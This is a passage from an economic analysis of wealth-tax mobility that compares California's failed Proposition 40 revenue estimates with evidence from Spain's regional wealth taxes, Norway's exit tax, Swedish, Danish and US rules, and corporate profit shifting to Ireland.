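The sponsors published the final text on 26 November 2025, and the residence date followed five weeks later. They chose an early date to give people less time to leave once they knew the tax was coming.

The closest evidence on American billionaires comes from estate taxes, which some states charge when a resident dies. In *Taxing Billionaires* (2023), as Boll and colleagues report it, Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that a state estate tax reduces the number of people on the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, who die in the state by 35%. The taxes took an average of 8.25% of a billionaire's estate. Boll and colleagues scaled the response down to a 5% tax:

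35% × (5 ÷ 8.25) ≈ 21%

This suggests that if California had announced its tax well in advance, it might have lost about a fifth of the tax base. The figure could be lower, because people can prepare for an estate tax for decades, and Moretti and Wilson found a smaller response among younger billionaires. It could also be higher, because the 35% counts people, not dollars, and in California a few people hold much of the money.

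Because of the early date, anyone who left after New Year's Day would still have owed the tax. Buying a house in Florida before then wouldn't have been enough to avoid it, since California considers a person's wider personal and business ties when deciding who is a resident.

Setting the date this way works only if it surprises taxpayers, and Boll and colleagues accept that a state can't keep surprising the same people. It was also open to legal challenge, because Californians would have been voting in November on a tax that depended on where people had lived in January. In *Correcting the Record*, a reply to critics, Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske argue that most of the legal objections are old ones that courts have repeatedly rejected. The measure failed, so no court will have to decide whether they are right.

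### One hundred billion dollars or a net loss

Galle and colleagues started with 213 billionaires worth $2.18 trillion in total. A 5% tax on that is $109 billion, and they took off 10% for avoidance, which leaves about $100 billion. Some of the report's authors drafted the measure, and one of them, the economist Emmanuel Saez, gave unpaid advice on its design and expected revenue. Saez is also an author of the paper by Boll and colleagues, which updated the estimate. They removed Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who had moved away years earlier, and used share prices from July 2026:

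$2,307 billion × 5% × 90% ≈ $104 billion

Joshua Rauh and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, expected the tax to raise only about $40 billion. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, a summary of their study, shows how they calculated this. Rauh campaigned against the tax and debated Saez at Stanford in March 2026.

1. They began with the same 5% of about $2.19 trillion, or $109.5 billion. Removing Ellison, other people who no longer lived in California, and directly owned homes brought this down to $94.2 billion.
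2. Six billionaires publicly left between 15 October 2025, when the initiative was announced, and New Year's Day. According to the Hoover Institution, they were worth $536 billion. Removing them left $67.5 billion.
3. Studies of European wealth taxes suggested that the full response would be close to double the announced departures. Allowing for billionaires who left quietly brought the estimate down to about $40 billion.

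They then subtracted the future income tax that the leavers would have paid California, and estimated a net loss of $24.7 billion. In a later version, Rauh and colleagues allowed for the risk of losing in court. They cut expected revenue to about $30 billion and raised the net loss to $38.9 billion.

The two sides now agree about Ellison, and the rise in share prices has more than made up for his absence. They still disagree about who left in time, how much income tax the leavers would have paid, and how long they will stay away.

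### Who had left by New Year's Day

Page and Brin are among the six. Together they hold almost a quarter of all California billionaire wealth, so where they live could change the revenue by roughly a quarter.

Boll and colleagues reviewed press reports on the best-known cases and think Page may have a plausible claim to have left in time, since he reportedly spends most of his time in Florida and has hardly been in California since late December 2025. Brin reportedly divides his time between Nevada and California and still works at Google's offices in Silicon Valley, so they expect the state would have counted him as a resident. Zuckerberg bought property in Florida but still runs Meta from California, and even Rauh and colleagues date his announced exit to February 2026, which was too late. Three less wealthy billionaires, Peter Thiel, Don Hankey and Travis Kalanick, may have left in time.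 If those three and Page all avoided the tax, revenue would fall from $104 billion to $89 billion.

Rauh and colleagues took the announced departures largely at face value, which probably overstates how many would have counted legally. But Boll and colleagues relied on newspaper accounts of where people sleep and work, and tax officials would have had far better evidence. Brin's case alone was worth more than $10 billion.

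The allowance for quiet departures is harder to defend. Leaving quietly helped only people who left before New Year's Day, about eleven weeks after the measure was announced, unless a court struck down that cutoff. The people in the European studies had years to respond to an annual tax.

Both teams use a mobility semi-elasticity of 10 but apply it differently. At that value, a permanent 5% annual tax drives away about 40% of the base, and a permanent 1% tax about 10%. Proposition 40 would have cost its taxpayers roughly as much as a 1% annual tax that ended after five years. Boll and colleagues say that Rauh's team modelled the response as though people expected to pay 5% every year, which would greatly overstate the response to a tax that really happened only once.

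The $104 billion figure is also uncertain. Galle and colleagues justified the 10% allowance for avoidance by arguing that the measure had few loopholes and that officials could audit about 200 people one by one, but they did not estimate it from data. Boll and colleagues also think that *Forbes* misses many smaller billionaires. Based on the pattern of fortunes above $4.5 billion, they infer that California has about 617 billionaires rather than 249, which would add $24 billion in revenue. Nobody has identified these extra billionaires, and the state would have had to find them before taxing them.

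### How much income tax the leavers would have paid

When an owner leaves, California loses the owner's personal income tax but keeps most of the tax on the owner's company, because the state taxes corporate profit according to where the customers are. A company that makes a fifth of its American sales in California pays the state's corporate tax on a fifth of its American profit, wherever its founder lives.

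Rauh and colleagues estimated that California's billionaires pay $3.3–5.8 billion a year in state income tax, while Boll and colleagues put the average at about $3 billion for 2019–2025. Neither team could see the billionaires' California tax returns, so both started from figures for the state's highest earners and adjusted them downwards, because the wealthiest people don't have the highest taxable incomes. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the size of this adjustment. Rauh's team assumed in its central case that the wealthiest have 78.4% of the income of the highest earners, while Boll's team assumed 50%. The 50% figure is probably more accurate because it comes from a study that matched members of the Forbes 400 to their tax returns.

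Which billionaires leave matters even more. If income tax were proportional to wealth, Page and Brin would pay nearly a quarter of the $3 billion, or about $750 million a year. Boll and colleagues calculate from company filings that the two together paid an average of $128 million a year on their Alphabet holdings. California therefore loses little income tax when they leave, because of the same low payments that supporters used to justify a wealth tax.

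To compare a yearly loss with a one-time gain, Rauh's team used a standard formula for a payment that continues for ever:

present value = annual loss ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. With the 1.5% gap that Boll and colleagues say the study used, each $1 billion of annual loss counts as about $67 billion today. The table applies that multiplier to both of Boll's scenarios and treats the losses as permanent, although Boll and colleagues think they would fade. For Rauh's estimates, the loss is the published revenue minus the published net result.

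| Estimate | Wealth tax revenue | Income tax lost, present value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boll, main estimate | $104 billion | $10 billion | +$94 billion |
| Boll, more billionaires leave | $89 billion | $34 billion | +$55 billion |
| Rauh, first version | $40 billion | $65 billion | −$25 billion |
| Rauh, later version | $30 billion | $69 billion | −$39 billion |

California gains money under Boll's figures even if nobody who leaves returns, but under Rauh's the result depends on how long people stay away. A present-value loss of $65 billion implies about $1 billion a year. If that lasted only five years, the state would lose about $5 billion and keep most of the $40 billion.

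The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Proposition 40* (2026), expected the tax to raise "tens of billions of dollars" and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. This is compatible with either Rauh's result or Boll's, though it sounds closer to Boll's. A permanent loss of $900 million a year would be worth $60 billion at the same 1.5%, which is more than Rauh's revenue estimate and less than Boll's.

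### Would they have come back?

Boll and colleagues argue that a permanent response to a one-time tax makes no economic sense. They expect that if no second tax followed, some of the people who left would return and new founders would replace the rest. Saez said at the Stanford debate that no other place in the country lets people build fortunes so quickly, according to SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute. He added that if some billionaires found the tax too high and left, "so be it".

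Rauh and colleagues reasonably reply that billionaires had little reason to believe the tax would happen only once. Californians approved a supposedly temporary increase in top income tax rates in 2012, and later extended it to 2030. Boll and colleagues themselves write that passing the measure would make similar taxes more likely, in California and elsewhere. The union that sponsored the measure now plans to try again in 2028. For a resident who expects to pay 5% every few years, moving away permanently is a sensible response, even if the sponsors call the tax one-time.

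The reply from Rauh's team overstates one legal point when it says that the measure would have permanently removed California's 0.4% cap on taxes on financial assets. The new constitutional section in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* authorised only "a one-time tax" and set aside other constitutional limits for that purpose. A second tax would have needed another ballot measure or a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. But a state that has passed one wealth tax and built an office to collect it can more easily pass another, which matters to someone deciding where to live long term.

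Past income tax payments may also understate what California loses. If Page sold $100 billion of shares while living in California, he could owe the state about $13 billion, since nearly all of the price would be gain. California would get nothing if he moved before selling. But he may never sell. He could give the shares to charity or leave them to heirs, and under current law the gain could then escape income tax.

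Rauh and colleagues also worry that people who have not yet made a fortune might found their companies in another state. Boll and colleagues looked for signs of this in start-up investment. From 2006 to 2024, California companies received an average of 47.7% of equity investment in American start-ups. The share rose to 60.3% in 2025 and 81.6% in the first half of 2026, after the proposal became public. A few enormous deals, above all for Anthropic and OpenAI, drove the increase, so it shows little more than that the threat of the tax didn't stop the AI boom. A founder who chose Austin over San Francisco in 2026 would hardly affect these figures for years.

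### A tax that came back every year

A one-time tax can't fund a regular AI dividend, so Boll and colleagues' calculation for a permanent 1% tax on the same people is more useful here. With $2.3 trillion of wealth and nobody leaving, the tax would raise $23 billion a year. At a semi-elasticity of 10, a tenth of the base leaves, and revenue falls to $20.8 billion. The state also loses the leavers' income tax, worth 0.2% of their wealth, or almost $0.5 billion. The remaining $20.3 billion is 88% of the original amount. Divided equally, it would pay each Californian about $520 a year.

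The calculation leaves out how a permanent tax would gradually shrink fortunes, removing roughly another 15% of the tax base after several decades.

Billionaires already pay 0.2% of their wealth in state income tax, so by the 1/*e* rule from the previous section, a small permanent tax would fail to raise any money only if the semi-elasticity were above 500. Boll and colleagues check whether that is plausible. With a semi-elasticity of 500, exempting billionaires from California's income tax would multiply their wealth in the state by 2.7, raising California's share of American billionaire wealth from a quarter to about two-thirds, which hardly anyone would predict.

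The 88% is much less certain than this upper limit. It relies on average responses among Swiss and Spanish millionaires. Averages are a poor guide to California, where either Google founder could remove more than a tenth of the tax base by leaving, which could equal the entire predicted response. Boll and colleagues also concede that a larger permanent tax that would noticeably reduce the concentration of wealth is "difficult to implement below the federal level".

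### The votes of November 2026

Californians rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to the Associated Press count in Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the measure from early on. So did allies such as the state's largest teachers' union, who argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's budget problems.

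Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which billionaires had put on the ballot to counter the tax. It led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted when the Associated Press said it was set to pass, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The measure stops the state from introducing any new tax on shares, stakes in private companies, patents or other personal property. Billionaires gave the campaign $159 million, and its advertisements presented the measure as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026).

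Proposition 42 also bars new state taxes that depend on a person's status before the tax takes effect, according to the California Secretary of State's official summary. This rules out the early residence date that Proposition 40 relied on. Even if the union gets around the ban on wealth taxes in 2028, it may have to give billionaires notice. The 21% loss extrapolated from estate taxes would then be a better guide than assuming that almost nobody can leave in time.

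The result provides very little evidence about mobility. No billionaire filed a wealth tax return, and no court decided whether Brin lived in California or Nevada. The reported departures were responses to a proposal, so the state may lose some income tax without having collected any wealth tax. The next few years could test the prediction by Boll and colleagues that the response will fade if no wealth tax follows. Proposition 42 makes such a tax less likely, so they should expect leavers to return or new fortunes to replace them. If Page were still in Florida in 2035, that would be some evidence for Rauh, although he might have stayed for other reasons.

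On the same day, voters in Washington State kept a new 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. With most counties reporting on election night, 58.1% had voted against repealing it, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026). The state's voters had last supported an income tax in 1932, and had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in the past century. Americans For Tax Fairness (2026), a campaign group, cites a projection that the tax would raise $3.1 billion in its first year. The tax does not take effect until 2029, according to Young-Flynn's *WA initiatives saw mixed results, while progress prevailed nationwide* (2026), and the state supreme court could still strike it down.

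American voters will evidently support some taxes on the rich, even in a state with a long record of rejecting them. The reason Washington and California voted differently is less clear. Washington's tax was on income and California's was on wealth, but the side with more money also won in both states. In Washington, the union-funded campaign to keep the tax raised more than three times as much as the campaign to repeal it.

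The income tax is by far the weaker of the two taxes on AI fortunes. It taxes highly paid engineers and executives every year, but a founder who never sells shares has little income to tax, and one who plans to sell can leave Washington before doing so.

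## Spain and Norway: a national tax floor and an exit tax

Spain and Norway have both tried to stop wealthy people from escaping a tax by moving. Spain's national government set a minimum wealth tax that applies in every region, and Norway taxes emigrants on their unrealised gains. Evidence from Spain is one of the two sources for the semi-elasticity of 10 that both teams of economists used for California.

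### Madrid's zero rate

Spain introduced a wealth tax in 1978 and suspended it from 2008 to 2010. People pay the tax to the region where they have their main home. When the national government brought it back in 2011, generally for people with more than €700,000 of taxable wealth, the region of Madrid immediately gave its residents a credit for the full amount. Andalusia, Catalonia and Extremadura raised their rates above the national schedule. A wealthy person from Barcelona who registered a main home in Madrid could then stop paying wealth tax, even on an apartment building in Barcelona.

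In *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination*, Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano (2024) followed people just before and after the change, using income tax returns linked to older wealth tax records. They compared people above the €700,000 threshold with people who had €600,000 to €700,000 and so owed nothing. Before 2011, Madrid was becoming more popular with both groups at a similar pace. Afterwards, the pace rose only among those who owed the tax. Within six years, Madrid had about 7.5% more wealthy taxpayers than it would otherwise have had, and the other regions had up to 1.7% fewer. In the top tax bracket, for wealth above €11.4 million, Madrid's increase was more than 20%.

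Outside Madrid the average tax rate, weighted by taxpayers' wealth, was 0.98%. Dividing 7.5% by that difference gives a mobility semi-elasticity of a little under 8. Agrawal and colleagues estimate it at about 8 with a full set of controls and almost 11 without them, and Boll and colleagues summarise the result as 8 to 10. But if every taxpayer counts equally, the average tax rate is only 0.37% and the semi-elasticity roughly triples. Weighting by wealth is better for predicting revenue, because the richest people pay most of the tax and also responded most.

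Some of these people probably never moved. Taxpayers could change region by giving a new address on the tax form, and they had to prove the move only if audited. Auditors never checked more than 2% of wealth tax returns in a year. The national tax agency had little reason to audit more, because all the revenue went to the regions, and the regions needed the agency's data to investigate on their own. Regional authorities found some false claims, but nobody knows how many there were. People who kept a second home for their own use were more likely to switch to Madrid, while the self-employed were no more likely to switch than anyone else, which may be a sign that some moves were false.

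A region loses the same revenue whether a move is real or fake, but better audits can stop only the fake ones. The Spanish estimate may therefore overstate what would happen in California, which checks residence much more strictly.

The other regions also lost income tax, because people who change their main home take that with them too. Wealthy taxpayers paid about six times as much income tax as wealth tax. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the moves cost the other regions 5% of their wealth tax revenue and 2.5% of their income tax revenue, and that Madrid gained 5% in income tax. (The income tax percentages presumably refer to what wealthy people pay, since those who owe wealth tax are only about 0.5% of adults.)

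This gain is a weak justification for Madrid's zero rate, though it was a common one. In the simulations, Madrid would have collected more in total if all the regions had agreed on a positive rate, even one close to zero. Small tax differences between the other regions had no visible effect on where people lived, which suggests that a minimum tax could stop most of the movement without making rates equal across regions.

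### A minimum tax above the regions

In September 2022 Andalusia followed Madrid in giving its residents a full credit. The national government responded with a "solidarity tax" on large fortunes. The law took effect in the last days of December 2022 and applied to wealth held on 31 December. The tax has a €700,000 allowance and a zero rate on the next €3 million, and its rates then rise from 1.7% to 3.5%. Taxpayers subtract any wealth tax they have paid to their region from the bill.

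Someone with €10 million of wealth after the allowance owes about €169,000 in regional wealth tax in a region that uses the national schedule. The solidarity tax on the same fortune is about €138,000, but the regional tax is credited against it, so the person owes nothing more. Madrid has no regional tax to credit, so the same person there now pays the €138,000 to the national government. Moving to Madrid used to save about €169,000 a year and now saves about €31,000. People with less than €3.7 million can still save the whole regional tax, because they don't owe the solidarity tax.

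Madrid's regional government challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it took away the region's control over its own tax. The court rejected the challenge in November 2023. Madrid could keep its zero rate, but this no longer saved its richest residents much, and the tax they paid went to the national government. The solidarity tax raised €623 million in its first year, about €555 million of it from Madrid.

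In December 2023 Madrid changed its credit so that people who would owe the solidarity tax pay the same amount to the region instead. A region has a strong reason to do this once a floor exists, because it can raise its own tax up to the floor without making any resident worse off. The minimum tax on companies gives low-tax countries a similar reason to collect the money themselves.

The government created the solidarity tax for two years, but at the end of 2023 it extended the tax until Spain reforms its regional finance system. Spain still had a wealth tax in October 2026, when Michel (2026) argued in *Even Where They Still Exist, Wealth Taxes Are Costly* that such taxes suffer from avoidance, disappointing revenue and capital flight. The solidarity tax did raise less than half of the €1.5 billion the government had forecast for its first year. But later national receipts are a poor measure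 of whether the floor works, because the better it works, the more of the money goes to the regions.

The cap and exemptions in Spain's wealth taxes are a bigger weakness for taxing AI fortunes. The cap, which is based on income, can cut a person's wealth tax by up to 80%, which would suit a founder who never sells shares. Spain also exempts many stakes in businesses that the owner helps to run. Boll and colleagues call this kind of exemption the main weakness of European wealth taxes, and note that it would shelter most billionaire wealth. A national floor can't collect tax on shares that national law exempts, even though it can stop regions from undercutting each other.

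It also can't stop people from leaving Spain. Very few did in the years that Agrawal and colleagues studied, partly because Spain still taxes emigrants on assets they keep in the country. Norway has had more trouble with emigration.

### Norway's tax increase and the moves to Switzerland

Norway taxes wealth nationally and, unlike Spain, includes shares in people's own companies. In November 2021 a new government proposed raising the rate from 0.85% to 0.95%, and to 1.1% on wealth above 20 million kroner (about $2 million). It also raised the tax on dividends from 31.64% to 35.2%. Both increases applied from 2022.

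Norway's wealth tax on business owners rose by more than the change in rates, because the tax also counted more of the value of their shares. It counted 55% of that value in 2021 and 80% by 2023, so the top effective rate on shares rose from about 0.47% (0.85% × 55%) to 0.88% (1.1% × 80%).

Some very rich people left Norway, including the industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke, who announced a move to Switzerland in 2022 (Common Dreams). The newspaper Dagens Næringsliv counted 30 multimillionaires and billionaires who left that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined, according to Reason (2023). A Reuters analysis carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025) put the number of departed millionaires in the hundreds. These counts use different wealth thresholds and include people who would have left anyway.

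Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, used population and tax registers to separate the effect of the tax from ordinary emigration. She compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group that emigrated rose from 0.2% a year to more than 2% in 2022, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Those who left had paid about 2.3% of all wealth tax revenue the year before.

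*Norway's Wealth Taxes Drive a Few Rich People Away* (Heidelberger, 2026) quotes results from the economist Marius Ring, who studied the reforms over a longer period. Ring finds that at most 100 people left because of the reforms, mostly in 2022 and 2023. Wealth tax revenue rose by 71.5% between 2021 and 2024, and would have risen by 75% without these departures. Norway thus lost about 2% of its wealth tax revenue, or roughly a twentieth of the increase. Dividing that 2% by the rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the tax on shares gives a semi-elasticity of around 5, although the higher dividend tax probably caused some of the departures too.

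Blandhol's long-run prediction is far more pessimistic. In her model, the reform eventually reduces wealth tax revenue by more than 80%, mostly because owners leave. The difference comes largely from how long the departures last. If 2% of the richest households left every year and nobody returned or replaced them, half would be gone after about 35 years. But 2022 was an unusual year, and Blandhol treats her estimate as an upper bound. Ring's finding that the departures were mostly over by the end of 2023 is evidence against assuming they would continue for decades.

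However, Ring's results don't show that a wealth tax would be safe without other defences, because Norway was tightening its exit tax at the same time. Wealthy Norwegians are apparently still leaving. In August 2026, *Slår alarm* (Elmelund, 2026) reported that more and more of them were moving to Switzerland, and that Nikolai Astrup, a Conservative politician, was alarmed.

Switzerland, a refuge from Norway's wealth tax, has a wealth tax of its own. *One of the world's richest countries has taxed personal wealth* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Zurich resident with $1 billion pays about 0.7% a year. That is slightly below Norway's 0.88% on shares, although some other cantons charge far less. Switzerland generally doesn't tax private investors' gains on shares, so for many owners, avoiding Norway's tax on gains may have been worth more than avoiding its wealth tax. Emigrants to Switzerland also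 benefited from a tax treaty. Norway can normally keep taxing people for three years after they leave, but under the treaty it loses this right from the first day.

### How the exit tax changes the decision to leave

Norway already had an exit tax in 2022, but owners with untaxed gains could easily avoid it by living abroad for five years before selling. On 29 November 2022 the government removed the five-year limit, with effect from the day it was announced, so that nobody could leave before the change applied. Emigrants could still put off paying indefinitely if they kept their shares.

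In March 2024 the government closed that gap too. People who leave must now pay within 12 years. They can pay at once, in 12 equal instalments without interest, or in a single payment with interest at the end. If they move back during that time and still own the shares, the tax lapses.

Suppose a founder's shares cost 100 million kroner and are now worth 1 billion, and the founder can move from Norway to a country that taxes neither wealth nor gains. The unrealised gain is 900 million kroner, and at Norway's current rate of 37.84% the tax on it is about 341 million. Norway's wealth tax on the shares is 8.8 million a year.

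If the founder plans to sell next year and there is no exit tax, moving first saves 341 million kroner. With an exit tax, the founder owes that amount either way, so moving saves only future taxes. In this case, the exit tax collects only what Norway would have collected if the founder had stayed.

A founder who never plans to sell pays 8.8 million kroner a year in wealth tax by staying. If the shares kept the same value and the payments continued forever, they would be worth 176 million today at a discount rate of 5%. Under the 2022 rules, the founder could leave, defer the exit tax indefinitely and save the whole 176 million. Under the 2024 rules, leaving means paying about 28.4 million a year for 12 years, which is worth roughly 252 million today. That is more than the founder would save in wealth tax, so the founder stays.

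The deadline therefore lets the exit tax protect the wealth tax. It also makes leaving expensive for people who aren't trying to avoid tax, such as a founder who moves abroad to be near family and would never have sold their shares.

The result reverses if the founder expects the shares to gain 2% a year, because the wealth tax saved by leaving is then worth about 293 million kroner, more than the exit tax. An exit tax covers only the gains up to the day of departure, so it collects least from people who leave early. An AI founder who emigrates when the company is worth 20 million kroner pays almost no exit tax, even if the company is worth 20 billion ten years later.

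An exit tax can also be much lighter than Norway's. In Blandhol's model, charging emigrants 1% of their firm's market value keeps enough of the most productive owners in the country to turn the reform's long-run effect on output from a 1.3% loss into a gain. This result depends on her finding that firms do worse when the owner lives abroad. Before the reform, the revenue of such firms fell by an average of 12.6% in the three years after the owner left. But some of these owners may have left because the business was already in trouble, and Ring finds that after the reform, firms whose owners left did not cut investment.

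### What European law allows

European governments can't simply demand the whole tax when someone leaves. EU law gives citizens the right to live and do business in other member states, and a tax due only because someone moved can discourage moving. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against France for taxing emigrants' gains on shares immediately, when people who stayed paid only on sale. Two years later, in a Dutch case, the court accepted that a country may calculate the tax on the day of departure. But the country must let individuals postpone payment without providing a financial guarantee, and must take account of later losses on the shares.

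The court has given governments more room to tax companies, allowing them to collect the exit tax in five annual instalments. It is less clear when a government can make individuals pay before they have sold their assets. In 2019 the court also protected a German who had moved to Switzerland, under the EU's free movement agreement with that country.

Norway is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, which gives similar rights to Norwegians who move to EU countries. Switzerland is outside that area. Norway therefore probably has more freedom to tax people who leave for Switzerland than people who leave for Portugal, and its 12-year deadline is more open to challenge for those who move to Portugal.

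Sweden, which has no formal exit tax, can instead tax people's gains when they sell assets within ten years of leaving. This avoids taxing them on money they haven't received. But an owner who can wait ten years to sell escapes the tax, and the Swedish authorities have to keep track of people who live abroad.

### Moves between regions and between countries

Most estimates of how wealth taxes affect mobility come from moves within a country. For Switzerland, Brülhart and colleagues compared cantons that changed their wealth taxes by different amounts. As Boll and colleagues report the results, taxable wealth was 43% lower for each additional percentage point of tax, but only 24% of that response came from people moving:

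43% × 24% ≈ 10%

Most of the other 33 percentage points came from people who stayed and declared less wealth. They may have saved less, moved money into exempt assets, chosen lower valuations or hidden wealth. The size of this response is very uncertain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a much smaller estimate from the same Swiss research, under which a 1% wealth tax would reduce declared wealth by less than 1%.

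People move between countries much less. In *Taxing Top Wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2024) studied Sweden, where a centre-right coalition unexpectedly won the 2006 election and abolished the wealth tax a few months later. They compared households in the richest 2% with households below the tax threshold. Abolition made the wealthy about 30% less likely to emigrate, but so few had been emigrating that a one-point tax increase would eventually reduce the number of wealthy households by only about 2%. Tax cuts in Denmark in 1989 and 1996 produced similar results.

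| Where | Type of move | Wealthy taxpayers or their wealth lost per percentage point of tax |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Between regions | 8–10% |
| Switzerland | Between cantons | About 10% |
| Sweden and Denmark | Between countries | About 2% |

Regions lose more than countries do because moving within a country is easier. Someone who moves from Valencia to Madrid keeps the same language, passport and health system, and can often keep the same job. Many also have a second home they can move to, or falsely claim to live in. Emigrants give up much more, and the country they leave may keep taxing them for years.

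A low regional rate doesn't always attract people, however. In *Behavioral responses to wealth taxation*, Iacono and Smedsvik (2023) found that few taxpayers moved to Bø, a small municipality in northern Norway, after it cut its wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 0.35% in 2021. Madrid's zero rate had a much better chance of attracting people because many rich people already wanted to live in the capital.

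The Scandinavian figure of 2% may also be too low for AI founders. Sweden exempted private companies in which the owner held more than 25%, so many entrepreneurs had little wealth tax to escape. Denmark taxed business wealth, but at a time when running a company from abroad was harder. The rough figure of 5 from Norway's recent reforms may be a better guide, though it is about half the Spanish and Swiss estimates.

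Emigration affects the economy as well as tax revenue. Jakobsen and colleagues find that when a Swedish entrepreneur who owed wealth tax left, employment in their businesses fell by 33%, mostly because some of the firms closed. But other Swedish companies absorbed 45% of the closed firms, and most employees recovered quickly. The emigration caused by a one-point tax increase reduced employment across the whole economy by only 0.02%.

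For each extra dollar that a higher wealth tax would raise if nobody responded, governments lose an estimated 22 cents to emigration, including the other taxes that leavers would have paid, and another 54 cents because people who stay save less, avoid the tax or evade it. If the two losses can be added, about a quarter of the dollar is left. A government that stopped all emigration would still lose more than half of the dollar, so accurate valuations and few exemptions probably matter more than an exit tax.

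### Taxing citizens wherever they live

The United States has the strongest defence against owners who emigrate, because its citizens owe federal tax wherever they live. An American founder who moves to Zurich and sells shares still owes US tax on the gain, with a credit for foreign taxes. That includes any gain made after the move, which Norway's exit tax doesn't cover.

To escape, the founder has to give up citizenship. If someone worth $2 million or more does this, the government generally treats all their assets as sold the day before and taxes the gain above roughly $900,000. The top rate is 23.8%, so a founder with $10 billion of unrealised gains would owe about $2.4 billion. Boll and colleagues compare this to a very heavy one-time wealth tax. A 1% annual federal wealth tax on the same fortune would take about 24 years to cost as much, so few founders would renounce their citizenship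 just to avoid one. Americans who later receive gifts or inheritances from the former citizen can also owe a 40% tax on them.

The United States can lose foreign founders more easily than citizens. Its exit tax also applies to people who give up a green card after holding it for about eight years, but not to someone who built a company on a temporary visa and then went home.

Taxing citizens abroad doesn't reach the gains of founders who never sell their shares, either.

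Other countries would struggle to copy the American system. It relies on a 2010 law that requires foreign banks to report the accounts American residents hold with them. Banks comply because they need access to the American financial system, and Norway has no comparable leverage over them.

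## Ireland and the global minimum tax: profits that move on paper

An exit tax does nothing about a company that keeps its owners and engineers at home but books its profit abroad. Ireland has gained more from such profit shifting than almost any other country, and American technology and drug companies now pay for a large part of its public services. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax meant to discourage profit shifting. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has since obtained an exemption from much of it.

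### How a technology group moves its profit

A technology company earns much of its profit from intellectual property, such as software, patents and designs. These are legal rights, so one company in a group can transfer them to another by signing a contract. A subsidiary in a low-tax country buys the rights, or pays part of the development cost in return for the rights to foreign sales. This works best while the technology is unproven and the rights are cheap. The subsidiary then charges the group's sales companies a licence fee, as the patent subsidiary did in the earlier example of a firm in four countries.

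Tax law requires companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. Officials can easily check this for memory chips, which have a market price, but checking is much harder for technology that nobody outside the group has ever licensed.

Suppose a group trains an AI model in country A, gives ownership of it to a subsidiary in country B, and sells subscriptions in country C. Customers in C pay $1 billion a year. The sales company there spends $400 million on staff and computing, then pays $590 million of the remaining $600 million to the subsidiary in B as a licence fee. That subsidiary pays the laboratory in A $220 million to train and improve the model, which covers the laboratory's $200 million of costs plus a 10% markup.

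| Country | What the group does there | Profit | Tax rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains the model | $20 million | 25% | $5.0 million |
| B | Owns the model | $370 million | 12.5% | $46.3 million |
| C | Sells subscriptions | $10 million | 30% | $3.0 million |

The group pays about $54 million in tax on a profit of $400 million. If the laboratory in A owned the model, the group would pay about $100 million, with the same engineers and customers.

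Under the newer rules described earlier, the subsidiary in B can keep the licence income only if it has people who control the technology. Tax authorities can also revise the price of hard-to-value rights if the rights later earn far more than the group predicted. This could matter a lot for AI, because a developer that is losing money can plausibly sell the foreign rights to its next model cheaply, and that model may later earn billions.

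Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading AI developers do this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service have named Irish subsidiaries as the seller for customers in much of Europe, but the terms don't show who owns the models or where the profit ends up.

### How much profit moves

The best-known estimate of profit shifting comes from Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), who compared companies' profits with the wages they paid. Local companies typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for every dollar of wages, while foreign-owned companies in Ireland made about $8. They treated the excess profit of foreign-owned companies in tax havens as shifted from elsewhere. By this measure, multinationals moved more than $600 billion to havens in 2015, or 36% of the profit they made outside their home countries.

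People often misquote this result. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, for example, puts the shifted share at around 40% of "global corporate profits". Most corporate profit comes from companies operating in their own country, so the $600 billion shifted was only about 5% of the worldwide total.

Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued in *Double Counting Accounting* (2020) that researchers had overstated profit shifting. If an Irish holding company owns a German subsidiary, American survey data can count the German profit once in Germany and again in Ireland. Correcting for this cut one estimate of the American revenue loss from 30–45% of corporate tax revenue to 4–13%. The correction has less effect on the estimates of Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, who relied mainly on other data. But their comparison with local companies can mistake differences between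 industries for profit shifting, since a drug factory makes more profit per dollar of wages than a hairdresser does even if nobody shifts anything. Some of Ireland's profit comes from real factories, including a plant that *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026) describes as a key source of the active ingredient in weight-loss drugs.

Later estimates with the original method show little change in the share. Wier and Zucman put it at 37% in 2019, or nearly $1 trillion. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, found about 35% for 2022. All these figures predate the minimum tax.

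### A country that lives on other countries' profits

Irish companies and Irish subsidiaries of foreign companies made trading profits of €339 billion in 2024, according to the Irish tax authority's *Corporation Tax* (2026). That figure, before some large deductions, exceeds Ireland's modified national income, a measure that leaves out much of the multinationals' activity that exists on paper.

Ireland collected €34.7 billion in corporation tax in 2025. Without one-off money from Apple, the figure was €32.9 billion, 17% more than the year before and almost a third of all tax revenue. That €32.9 billion, divided equally among roughly 5.5 million residents, would be about €6,000 each, more than the $5,000 dividend in the imagined state.

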